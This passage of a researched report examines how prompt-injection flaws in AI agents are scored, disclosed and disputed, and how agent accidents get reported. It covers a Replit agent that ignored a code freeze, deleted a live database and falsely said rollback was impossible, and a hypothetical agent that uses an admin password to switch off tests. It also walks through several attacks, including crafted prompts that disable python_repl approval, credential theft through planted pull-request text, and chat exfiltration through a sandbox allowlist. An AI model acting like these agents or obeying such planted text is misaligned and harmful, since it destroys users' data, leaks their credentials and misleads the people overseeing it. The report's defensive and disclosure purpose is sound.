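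Amazon's record for CVE-2026-78379 is the most informative of the three. It concerns Strands Agents, Amazon's open source toolkit for building agents. One of its tools, python_repl, lets an agent run Python code on the computer that hosts it, but asks the operator for approval first. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) explains how an attacker could skip this step. A crafted prompt could get the model to use batch, a second tool that runs several others in one call, to pass python_repl a setting that turns off the approval request and lets the attacker's code run.

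Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw by making the tool read the setting only from the configuration of the computer it runs on, which the operator controls and the model can't change. The crafted prompt can still cause a model to request to run the code, but the operator will see the request. Amazon advised anyone who couldn't upgrade immediately to remove one of the two tools, since the attack needs both. It also advised against giving python_repl to any agent that reads untrusted content.

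Amazon had numbered at least four similar flaws in the same package over the previous six weeks. In each of them the model could control a setting that it shouldn't have been able to touch:

- AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) concerns a memory tool that let the model choose which server to connect to. Amazon classified it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a system to contact an address of the attacker's choosing.
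- AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) covers a web request tool that was supposed to send a credential only to approved sites, but let the model set the proxy (a server that relays the traffic). Amazon called this incorrect authorization.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes another way around an approval step, this time in the tool that runs operating system commands.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) deals with memory tools that kept customers' data apart using only a label, which the model could change.

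Amazon gave each of the five flaws its own CVE ID, as the rules recommend for flaws that a vendor can fix independently (rule 4.2.11), though it could have described them all as prompt injection and closed four as duplicates. These flaws are good evidence for NVIDIA's view of where most problems lie, because Amazon's engineers could repair them in the tools without making any model better at resisting planted instructions.

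### CWE-1427 as a type of weakness

Amazon's description of CVE-2026-78379 begins with "Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting", the name of CWE-1427, which is the Common Weakness Enumeration's entry for prompt injection. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE released it that November, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail*. GitLab had reserved its CVE ID before this entry existed.

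A product can have a weakness listed in MITRE's CWE catalog without having a flaw that qualifies for a CVE ID. For example, MITRE's catalog tool has the weakness CWE-1427 because users can insert instructions into its prompt, but it wouldn't get a CVE ID if the only result were harmless text about parrots.

The same distinction applies to a neighboring entry, CWE-1426, which covers products that fail to check a generative model's output against their security, content or privacy policies. A chatbot that prints a slur could have this weakness because MITRE includes content policies in the definition. To get a CVE ID for the slur, someone would still have to show that it harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability.

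Both entries place the mistake in the product that uses the model. The mitigations GCVE lists for CWE-1427 are also meant for application designers, and include treating anything a user can control as untrusted. NVIDIA and the working group take the same view, although careful design can't fully make up for a model that confuses data with instructions.

CNAs don't apply the CWE-1427 label consistently. Microsoft's EchoLeak record was originally under CWE-77, command injection, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It is now under CWE-74, a broader category for all kinds of injection, and it got its ID without CWE-1427. The record for Eclipse Theia cites CWE-1427 alongside CWE-829, which covers software that loads functions from an untrusted source, according to GCVE. Because records like EchoLeak's omit CWE-1427, the 29 records that cite it are an undercount of the prompt injection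 flaws with IDs. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of several AI agents, rather than such labels, to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks.

### Severity scores when an attack works only sometimes

CVSS has no field for a success rate. In version 3.1, the closest field is attack complexity, which is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and low if it doesn't. If a model follows instructions planted in an email three times in ten, the flaw could reasonably be rated high, because the attacker can't control whether the model follows them, or low, because the attacker can easily send another email.

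Scorers do disagree about complexity. GitLab rated the complexity of its private-issue flaw as high, while NVD rated it low, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), a copy of NVD's entry. NVD's overall score is still lower, because GitLab thought an attacker could also tamper with data and NVD didn't. GCVE shows that GitLab rated the complexity of a different prompt injection flaw as low, in a record updated in October 2026. GitLab's other ratings were the same for both flaws, so the change in complexity alone raises the CVSS score from 6.4 (medium) to 7.3 (high). GitLab doesn't explain either complexity rating in its records, so the ratings may have nothing to do with how often the model obeyed.

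CVSS version 4.0 also scores attack requirements, which cover conditions in the target's setup and attacks that may need several attempts. This suits language models better. Amazon said its consent bypass had such requirements, probably because the agent must have both tools, and NVD's *CVE-2026-78379 Detail* (2026) lists the resulting score of 9.2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-78379* uses version 3.1, rates the attack complexity as high and gives a score of 8.1.

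| Flaw | Scored by | CVSS version | Difficulty of the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab private issue | GitLab | 3.1 | High complexity | 6.4 |
| GitLab private issue | NVD | 3.1 | Low complexity | 5.7 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | 3.1 | Low complexity | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak | NVD | 3.1 | Low complexity | 7.5 |
| Strands consent bypass | Amazon | 4.0 | Low complexity, requirements present | 9.2 |
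| Strands consent bypass | Listed by CERT.hr | 3.1 | High complexity | 8.1 |

The two versions also weigh this answer very differently. For a flaw as damaging as Amazon's, high complexity lowers a version 3.1 score from 9.8 to 8.1, while attack requirements lower a version 4.0 score only from 9.3 to 9.2. Under version 4.0, an attack that works one time in a hundred could therefore score almost the same as one that always works.

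The biggest disagreement in the table is over EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored higher than NVD did. Reliability wasn't the reason, since both agreed that the attack was easy to carry out and needed no action from the victim. Microsoft gave the higher score because it judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could slightly affect the integrity of data. An attack's reach is particularly hard to judge when an assistant is connected to a company's mail and files, because it isn't obvious where the assistant ends and the other systems begin.

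A score also can't reflect which model the product uses. Operators can connect Strands to different models, and some presumably resist the crafted prompt better than others. None of the three records includes a model name or a success rate. CNAs could fix this by stating in the description which model they tested, on what date, and how many attempts succeeded, without needing any of the scoring systems proposed for AI.

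## What happened when researchers and vendors disagreed?

Researchers and vendors mostly agree about what an attack on an AI product does, but they disagree about whether it crossed a security boundary, whether the user had accepted the risk and whether the vendor could fix it. Sometimes a triager also applies the wrong rule. As a result, a flaw can receive a severity score of 9.4, a reward of $100 and no CVE ID.

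### Three coding agents that leaked credentials

Many projects on GitHub use AI agents for routine work. When someone opens an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start an agent that reads the text and responds. The agent needs credentials, such as a key for the AI service and a token for the repository. The text it reads may come from a stranger.

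Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that a stranger could plant instructions in that text and steal the credentials. He first attacked an Anthropic agent, then tested others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces the account he published on April 15.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. Guan planted instructions in a pull request, and the agent ran his commands and posted the stolen credentials as if they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment. GitHub had made its Copilot Agent harder to attack by adding three layers of protection against credential theft, but Guan got past all of them and obtained four credentials. That attack needed a victim to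 assign Copilot the issue containing the planted instructions. GitHub's page didn't display those instructions, so the victim would have had no warning.

All three vendors confirmed the attacks. Guan's account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give these outcomes:

| Agent | Vendor's verdict | Reward | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
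| Claude Code Security Review | Critical, CVSS 9.4 | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| Copilot Agent | Closed as a known issue, then reopened | $500 | No specific change, but GitHub was "exploring" restrictions |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID, so people on older versions had no official warning.

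Anthropic's score and its reward are compatible because the score reflects what an attacker gains if the attack works, while the reward depends on how much responsibility Anthropic accepts for preventing it. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The $100 matches what Anthropic's current policy offers for a report that leads the company to document a risk.

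Anthropic can reasonably argue that project owners share the responsibility. By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code, so a stranger can steal them only if the owner has chosen a riskier setting. But a security reviewer is meant to read code that might be hostile. If it is safe only with trusted contributors, it is least useful to projects that accept code from strangers, which need it most.

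GitHub closed Guan's Copilot report, saying that it was "a known issue" and that its staff "were unable to reproduce" the attack. Both could be true if GitHub knew about the underlying weakness but couldn't complete the theft. Guan replied that Copilot's own code contained a filter to keep these credentials away from the commands the agent runs. This was a good argument, because the filter strongly suggests that GitHub didn't want the agent to see the credentials. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

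The CVE rules make an allowance for imperfect defenses. GitHub could say this covers the filter, as only one layer of defense, but it doesn't cover the credential theft that followed.

Guan thinks the repairs at Anthropic and Google were too narrow. Google added instructions for the model to be careful but left it with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one command, and Guan argues that others could expose the same data. He would give each agent only the tools and credentials it needs for its job. He told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full attack on Anthropic's agent since the repair, so he is basing his claim that it remains vulnerable on the agent's design, not a new demonstration.

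### The same weakness at Black Hat

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented similar attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could let an attacker steal credentials and, in some cases, tamper with software that other people install.

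Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations, as *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) also reports. The vendors therefore couldn't blame careless customers. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hadn't set up their own agents safely, a small project with no security staff was unlikely to do better.

The vendors treated these reports more like ordinary vulnerabilities. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google gave its flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change could break existing setups. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow so that text planted in one stage would not carry over to the next. It also stated in its documentation that the file that had carried the attacker's instructions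 is untrusted. Novee warned that other organizations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

It isn't clear why the outcome was so different from April's. The vendors may have taken the problems more seriously this time because they were themselves the victims. Novee also traced the problems to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions, which engineers know how to change. Google responded in August by changing what the harness would allow, whereas in April it had changed its instructions to the model.

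Other researchers have found the same kind of weakness elsewhere. Microsoft discovered that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted text. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows in which an outsider posts an issue in an organization's public repository and obtains data from its private ones.

### A data theft that Anthropic closed as a safety issue

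Anthropic closed a report from Johann Rehberger after an hour, then accepted five days later that it had been wrong to do so. Rehberger describes this in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. By default, the sandbox allowed connections only to a short list of approved sites, mostly ones that distribute software components. The list also included Anthropic's service, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account.

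Rehberger showed that a document with planted instructions could make Claude retrieve the victim's latest chat and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. By his reading of Anthropic's documentation, an attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a time. The attack worked on his first try, then failed for a long while because Claude treated the instructions as suspicious. It worked again after he found a way to disguise them.

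Rehberger reported the data exfiltration flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne on October 25, 2025. Anthropic replied that the report was explicitly out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He published his findings, and by October 30 Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope. Rehberger describes the original decision as a "process hiccup" that Anthropic said it would address. He doesn't mention a reward.

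The mistake is understandable, since Anthropic's split between code and model responses doesn't make clear where a hijacked assistant belongs. But here a third party received a victim's private data through a network rule that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have closed that route without improving the model. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude connect only to the user's own account.

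SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger published. The publicity may have caused the reversal, or only brought the report to someone who knew the rules. Either way, the report would have stayed closed if Rehberger had accepted the first answer.

Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report, but the flaw remained exploitable. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, the security company PromptArmor used the flaw to steal files from it. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim gives Cowork access to a folder of property documents and then uploads a file with hidden instructions. Cowork sends a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. The main demonstration used Haiku, a smaller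 Claude model, but PromptArmor also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which was known to resist planted instructions better.

### Copilot tests with no other victim

In January 2026, John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, said that he had found four vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Copilot. TecnetOne, a security company that reviewed the dispute, writes that Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter, and ran commands in the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft closed his reports, saying that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by HackingPassion.

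According to TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that the behavior crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorized data or extra privileges. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, which he took as proof that the problem came from how Microsoft had built Copilot, not from an unavoidable limit of language models.

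Russell's comparison doesn't address Microsoft's reasons, which concerned harm, though it would rebut a claim that Microsoft couldn't have done better. Copilot could be worse than Claude at refusing these inputs and still not expose anything that belongs to someone else. The comparison is also between whole products, because Microsoft had just made Claude models a default part of Copilot for most business customers, according to HackingPassion.

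The isolated environment is meant for running commands, so Russell's finding would have counted as a vulnerability only if he had escaped the environment or reached another customer's data. Microsoft's blanket rule on system prompts excluded another of the findings. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP is less strict and considers whether the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces a security rule.

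The bypass of the upload filter, which blocks certain types of file, is the most debatable of Russell's findings. If the filter protects Microsoft's systems from malicious files, getting around it could be the first step of a serious attack, but if it only blocks formats Copilot handles badly, the bypass hardly matters. TecnetOne doesn't report what the filter was for or any harm Russell caused by bypassing it.

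Microsoft did fix another Copilot flaw that month, in its January security update. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how an attacker could hijack a victim's existing Copilot session through a crafted link. HackingPassion lists the victim's location, conversation history and recently accessed files among the data at risk. Malwarebytes knew of no real attacks. The two decisions suggest Microsoft applied its test consistently, because the crafted link let an attacker take another person's data and Russell's methods didn't.

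### Approval that never expires

Coding agents often ask whether the user trusts a project folder before they work in it. The security company Mindgard reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Gemini CLI remember the answer indefinitely, even after other people change the project. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* opens with a scenario in which a programmer who trusted a project months ago downloads the latest changes and asks the agent to fix a test. The changes contain an attack that gives an outsider control of the programmer's computer without the agent asking for approval again.

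The vendors said the agents were working as intended. Antunovic writes in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that none of them released a fix. Anthropic marked the report "Informative", a label for reports that need no action. OpenAI marked it informational, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". Antunovic wants the behavior changed but concedes that the vendors are right to call it deliberate.

The vendors' position has some merit. A programmer who runs code from a project already has to trust the people who write it, with or without an AI agent. Asking for approval again after every change would also train people to click "yes" without reading, so the prompt would soon stop protecting them.

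But consent should cover only what the user could have known about. The programmer in Mindgard's scenario approved a folder whose contents they could inspect, and the agent also applied that approval to a later change. An agent could limit further approval requests to changes in the files that control what it may run. Most project changes don't touch those files, so the requests would be rare enough for people to read.

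The wording of the prompt matters too. Adversa AI, another security company, examined four coding agents that start tools chosen by the project as soon as the user accepts the trust prompt. All four preselect "yes", so pressing Enter once is enough to run an attacker's code. Claude Code's prompt doesn't mention these tools, so it is hard to argue that a user who presses Enter there has agreed to run an unknown program.

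Adversa AI decided not to report the behavior to each company, arguing that "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". Judging each product by its intended behavior creates this problem. If every vendor copies the same risky design, each can cite the others as evidence that the design is normal, and no company receives a report that it has to answer.

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records a similar verdict from 2025. The vendor saw no security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature through which users mark a folder as safe, should prevent the attack. Tenable also had trouble finding anyone to take the report. It first wrote to GitHub on July 9, but GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On August 6, Tenable noticed that the product had become open source and that its security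 instructions now pointed to Microsoft, which opened a case the same day.

### Flaws that Anthropic had already found

Guan's second dispute with Anthropic was about a network sandbox in Claude Code that blocks connections to sites the user hasn't approved. He reported a way around the sandbox on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes his complaint that Anthropic hadn't assigned a CVE ID or mentioned the flaw in its release notes.

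Anthropic replied that it had put the fix in a public code repository on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code on March 31, three days before Guan's report. Guan places the fix two versions later. If Anthropic's dates are right, it had good grounds not to pay him. But the dates don't explain the missing CVE ID, because customers who had relied on the sandbox needed to know about the vulnerability no matter who found it.

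An earlier bypass of the same sandbox did get an ID, but the record named a software library inside Claude Code rather than Claude Code itself. Guan objected that most users wouldn't recognize the library's name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists a later sandbox escape, which relied partly on prompt injection in a malicious repository, under Claude Code's own name. So a flaw in Claude Code that involves prompt injection can get an ID, at least when the attacker also breaks out of a defined sandbox.

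Willison (2026) describes another case, in which researchers used a malicious website to make Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid nothing, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It then removed the feature that let Claude follow links within pages it had fetched. Finders can't check a claim of internal discovery as they could a date in a public repository, so they have to take the company's word for it.

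### Four causes of disagreement

Vendors use words such as "informative", "out of scope" and "known issue" for quite different objections. A finder who wants to challenge a decision has to work out which objection the vendor actually has:

| Vendor's position | Clearest case | Evidence that might change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The attack crossed no security boundary | Russell's tests of Copilot | Access to something that belongs to another person |
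| The user consented | Lasting approval of a folder | Proof that the user couldn't have known what they were approving |
| The product can't easily be fixed | GitHub's Copilot Agent | A specific, affordable repair |
| The report belongs elsewhere, by mistake | Rehberger's file theft | The program's own rules |

Disputes about boundaries are the easiest to argue from evidence. Guan changed GitHub's decision by finding the filter GitHub had built, and Russell might have had more success if he had shown what Copilot's upload filter protected. If the vendor never built a control, the researcher has to argue that it should have, and the vendor can call that a feature request.

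Consent is harder because vendors often infer it from documentation. Anthropic advised users who gave Claude network access to watch what it does and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly, but people usually give an agent a long task because they don't want to watch it. Rehberger pointed out that users might well assume the default setting was safe, since its name suggested that Claude could reach only sites that distribute software. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it isn't fair to tell people who don't program to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

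The lack of a complete fix can justify a slow or partial repair, but it doesn't justify denying that a flaw exists. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot quietly change the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which can then affect the next document. Microsoft made two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw. The altered figures harm the report's integrity just as much whether or not Microsoft has a third fix ready.

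GitHub's phrase "architectural limitation" similarly refers to how much work a repair would take. Customers can't tell from it whether an attacker can steal their credentials in the meantime.

Rehberger's case is the only one of these in which the vendor admitted a triage error. GitHub may also have made one in its first response to Guan, since its staff failed to reproduce an attack that he had completed, but it kept describing the weakness as known even after it paid. To correct a triage error, a vendor only has to apply its existing rules properly. If it changes its mind about a boundary or consent, it will probably have to treat other reports differently too, which may be why the folder-trust dispute has been so much harder to settle.

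### What each side has to gain

Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. PromptArmor, Mindgard, Adversa AI, Novee, Noma (which published *GitLost*) and Tenable all benefit if customers worry about AI agents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but calls one from the security company Zenity sobering. Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent, and a planted email caused the replica to send customer data to an attacker.

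Vendors gain from the opposite conclusion. A vendor that closes a report as intended behavior avoids paying a reward, changing the product and publishing an embarrassing advisory, and it is judging its own product. Microsoft has interests on both sides, since it owns GitHub, sells security products and investigated a flaw in an agent made by Anthropic, its competitor and supplier.

These interests distort some claims more than others. A researcher can't easily fake an attack that the vendor's own staff reproduce, and Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed Guan's attacks. Researchers can much more easily exaggerate how many customers are exposed, because that depends on settings they can't see. Guan's attacks on Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action work only where a project gives an agent secrets and lets strangers trigger it, and he says only that such projects "do exist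 in the wild". GitHub is better placed to count these projects, since they run on its service.

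## Where can someone report an agent that does harm with no attacker?

The disputes over coding agents all concerned attacks, even if the only attacker was a researcher running a test. An agent can do the same damage by mistake, but users then have fewer places to report it. OpenAI's safety bounty has a clause covering these cases. Google offers a feedback tool and Anthropic an email address, while Microsoft's rules have no obvious category. Outside the companies, people can submit cases to the AI Incident Database. New laws also require developers to report serious incidents, but most everyday failures fall below their thresholds.

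### Accidents and the definition of a vulnerability

An accident can still reveal a vulnerability, because the CVE Program's definition requires only that someone could exploit the weakness. If an agent can delete a live database by mistake, an attacker may be able to trigger the same deletion by planting text for it to read. The user would probably have to build that attack to prove it. Some accidents can't be turned into attacks this way, such as when the agent reads only files that its owner wrote and a stranger has nowhere to plant an instruction.

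The definition also covers violations of a security policy, and an agent arguably commits one when it changes data after its user has told it not to. The vendor could reply that an instruction typed into a chat is a request, and that a policy needs a control to enforce it.

Harm that an agent causes while pursuing a goal fits bug bounties even less well. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to switch the tests off. The software has no bug, and the agent was allowed to read the file. AI companies call this an alignment issue, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user wants. The closest human equivalent is an employee who misuses legitimate access, and bounties don't necessarily cover that either. Anthropic, for example, excludes compromises that involve an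 insider.

### What the four companies accept

Google asks people to report alignment issues through the feedback tools in its products, according to TechRadar. An accidental deletion might be incompetence rather than an alignment issue, but that wouldn't help the user much, because Google's highest-paid category covers only attacks and a report must demonstrate an in-scope threat, risk or vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

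Microsoft attributes content issues to "system malfunctions or malicious use", so a content report doesn't need an attacker. However, nearly all of its categories concern what an AI system generates, which doesn't cover deleting a database. Only the fairness category also mentions behavior. Microsoft describes the list as incomplete and welcomes reports about safety, so it might still investigate a deletion.

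Anthropic has an email address for "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns", which is broad enough to include an accident. The user may be unable to help Anthropic replicate the accident, though, because it may never happen again. Anthropic already holds users responsible for some effects of Claude Code's automatic editing mode, and it might also hold them responsible for files that the agent ruins in that mode.

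OpenAI accepts reports that one of its agents "performs some potentially harmful action" not listed elsewhere in the program, provided the report indicates "plausible and material harm". The clause doesn't require an attacker or a victim other than the user. It doesn't require actual damage either, so a finder could presumably demonstrate the problem with a test database. OpenAI doesn't define "material". The clause covers only OpenAI's own products, not agents that other companies build on its models.

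The clause has no minimum success rate, whereas planted instructions have to work at least half the time to qualify. This is sensible because rare accidents can add up without an attacker. If an agent wrongly deletes data once in 100,000 sessions and people run a million sessions a day, it will do so about ten times a day. A finder who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. For accidents this rare, a vendor will learn more by collecting users' reports and searching its own logs than by paying people to reproduce them.

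### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He blogged about the experiment on July 12, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On July 18 he wrote on X, in a post that The Stack reproduces, that the agent had deleted SaaStr's entire database. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the live system.

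The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried anyway and recovered the data. The agent also said it had panicked, which some coverage repeated as a confession. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

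Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saw the posts and contacted Lemkin. On July 20 he called the deletion "unacceptable" on X and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit began separating the databases that developers use for testing from those that serve customers. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the published app uses a separate one.

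Replit responded quickly to a complaint on social media and addressed the cause. But Lemkin was a well-known customer, and someone with few followers might have waited much longer for an answer.

### The same deletion with a planted instruction

Suppose the agent had instead read a web page containing a hidden instruction to delete the database. SaaStr would have lost the same records, and separate databases would have protected them just as well. Yet the four companies' rules treat the two cases very differently. This table assumes that the company receiving the report made the agent:

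| Company | The agent deletes the data by mistake | A planted instruction causes the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably product feedback | Rogue action, up to $15,000 in a coding agent such as Jules |
| Microsoft | No clear category | Critical if the victim doesn't have to click |
| OpenAI | Safety bounty, if the harm is plausible and material | Safety bounty, if the attack works half the time |
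| Anthropic | Safety email address | Unclear |

The version with a planted instruction could also get a CVE ID, because an outsider would have exploited a missing control to destroy data. Someone who noticed before the accident that Replit's agent could write to live databases might have reported that access as the flaw and demonstrated it with a planted instruction.

In a related case the same month, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into a release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant (AWS, 2025). AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes a prompt that instructed the assistant to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts, as though it were cleaning up the system. The code never worked because of a syntax error. It still received a CVE ID and a medium severity score of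 5.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) advises users to replace version 1.84.0 with 1.85.0.

The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker altered the product instead of planting text for it to read. AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) is a closer match. It responds to research showing that Amazon's coding agents could run commands from a malicious file without asking the user to confirm them. Amazon treated the missing confirmation as a security problem, and requiring confirmation would also help against an agent's own mistakes.

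### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as *Incident 1152*. The entry gives the date, names Replit and SaaStr, and links to five press reports. An automated classification marks the harm as unintentional and puts its cause under "lack of capability or robustness". The editors also link to a case from the same month in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files. Jack Vanlightly, who blogs about software, writes that this user, Anurag Gupta, had only been trying out the tool.

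Such a record helps researchers find similar accidents but is much less useful to a customer who wants to know whether a product is safe now. Unlike the CVE record for Amazon Q, the Replit entry doesn't list an affected or fixed version. Adding a case also doesn't oblige the vendor to investigate it.

The incident database normally accepts only incidents that someone has already reported elsewhere. The exception is a "variant", a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. Another Replit customer who lost a database in the same way could submit the case directly, but the first person to suffer a new kind of accident would need to get it reported elsewhere beforehand.

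Records based on news coverage can also be wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI incidents. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes "permanent data loss" to the agent, although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database more accurately reports that the false statement about the rollback delayed recovery.

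### California and New York

Neither state requires an attacker for an incident to be reportable, but both set the threshold very high. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

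- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

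A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it.

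Replit's agent arguably evaded its user's control when it ignored the code freeze, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Its false statement about the rollback misled a customer, but the deception clause covers only deception of the developer. Even 2,000 separate deletions costing $1 million each wouldn't qualify, because the $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident. Only whoever trained the frontier model has to report, so a company that only builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't.

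A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses almost the same definition and the same thresholds as California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

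### The European Union

The EU's definition reaches much smaller harms. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists. They are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word "malfunctioning" plainly covers accidents. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has separate duties to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.)

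The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but it sets out how a company can meet the duty. Companies that sign it agree to the following deadlines, which run from when they learn that their model was involved, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

| Result | Deadline for the first report |
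|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has also published a reporting template and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. That may reassure companies that worry about creating evidence for a lawsuit.

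The threshold for "serious" harm is less clear. The law firm DLA Piper criticizes the AI Act's terms as vague or undefined, and another firm, Latham & Watkins, notes that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting either. A company could reasonably conclude that a deleted database is serious harm to property if the loss puts its owner out of business, but not if the owner restores it.

### Everyday failures under the three sets of rules

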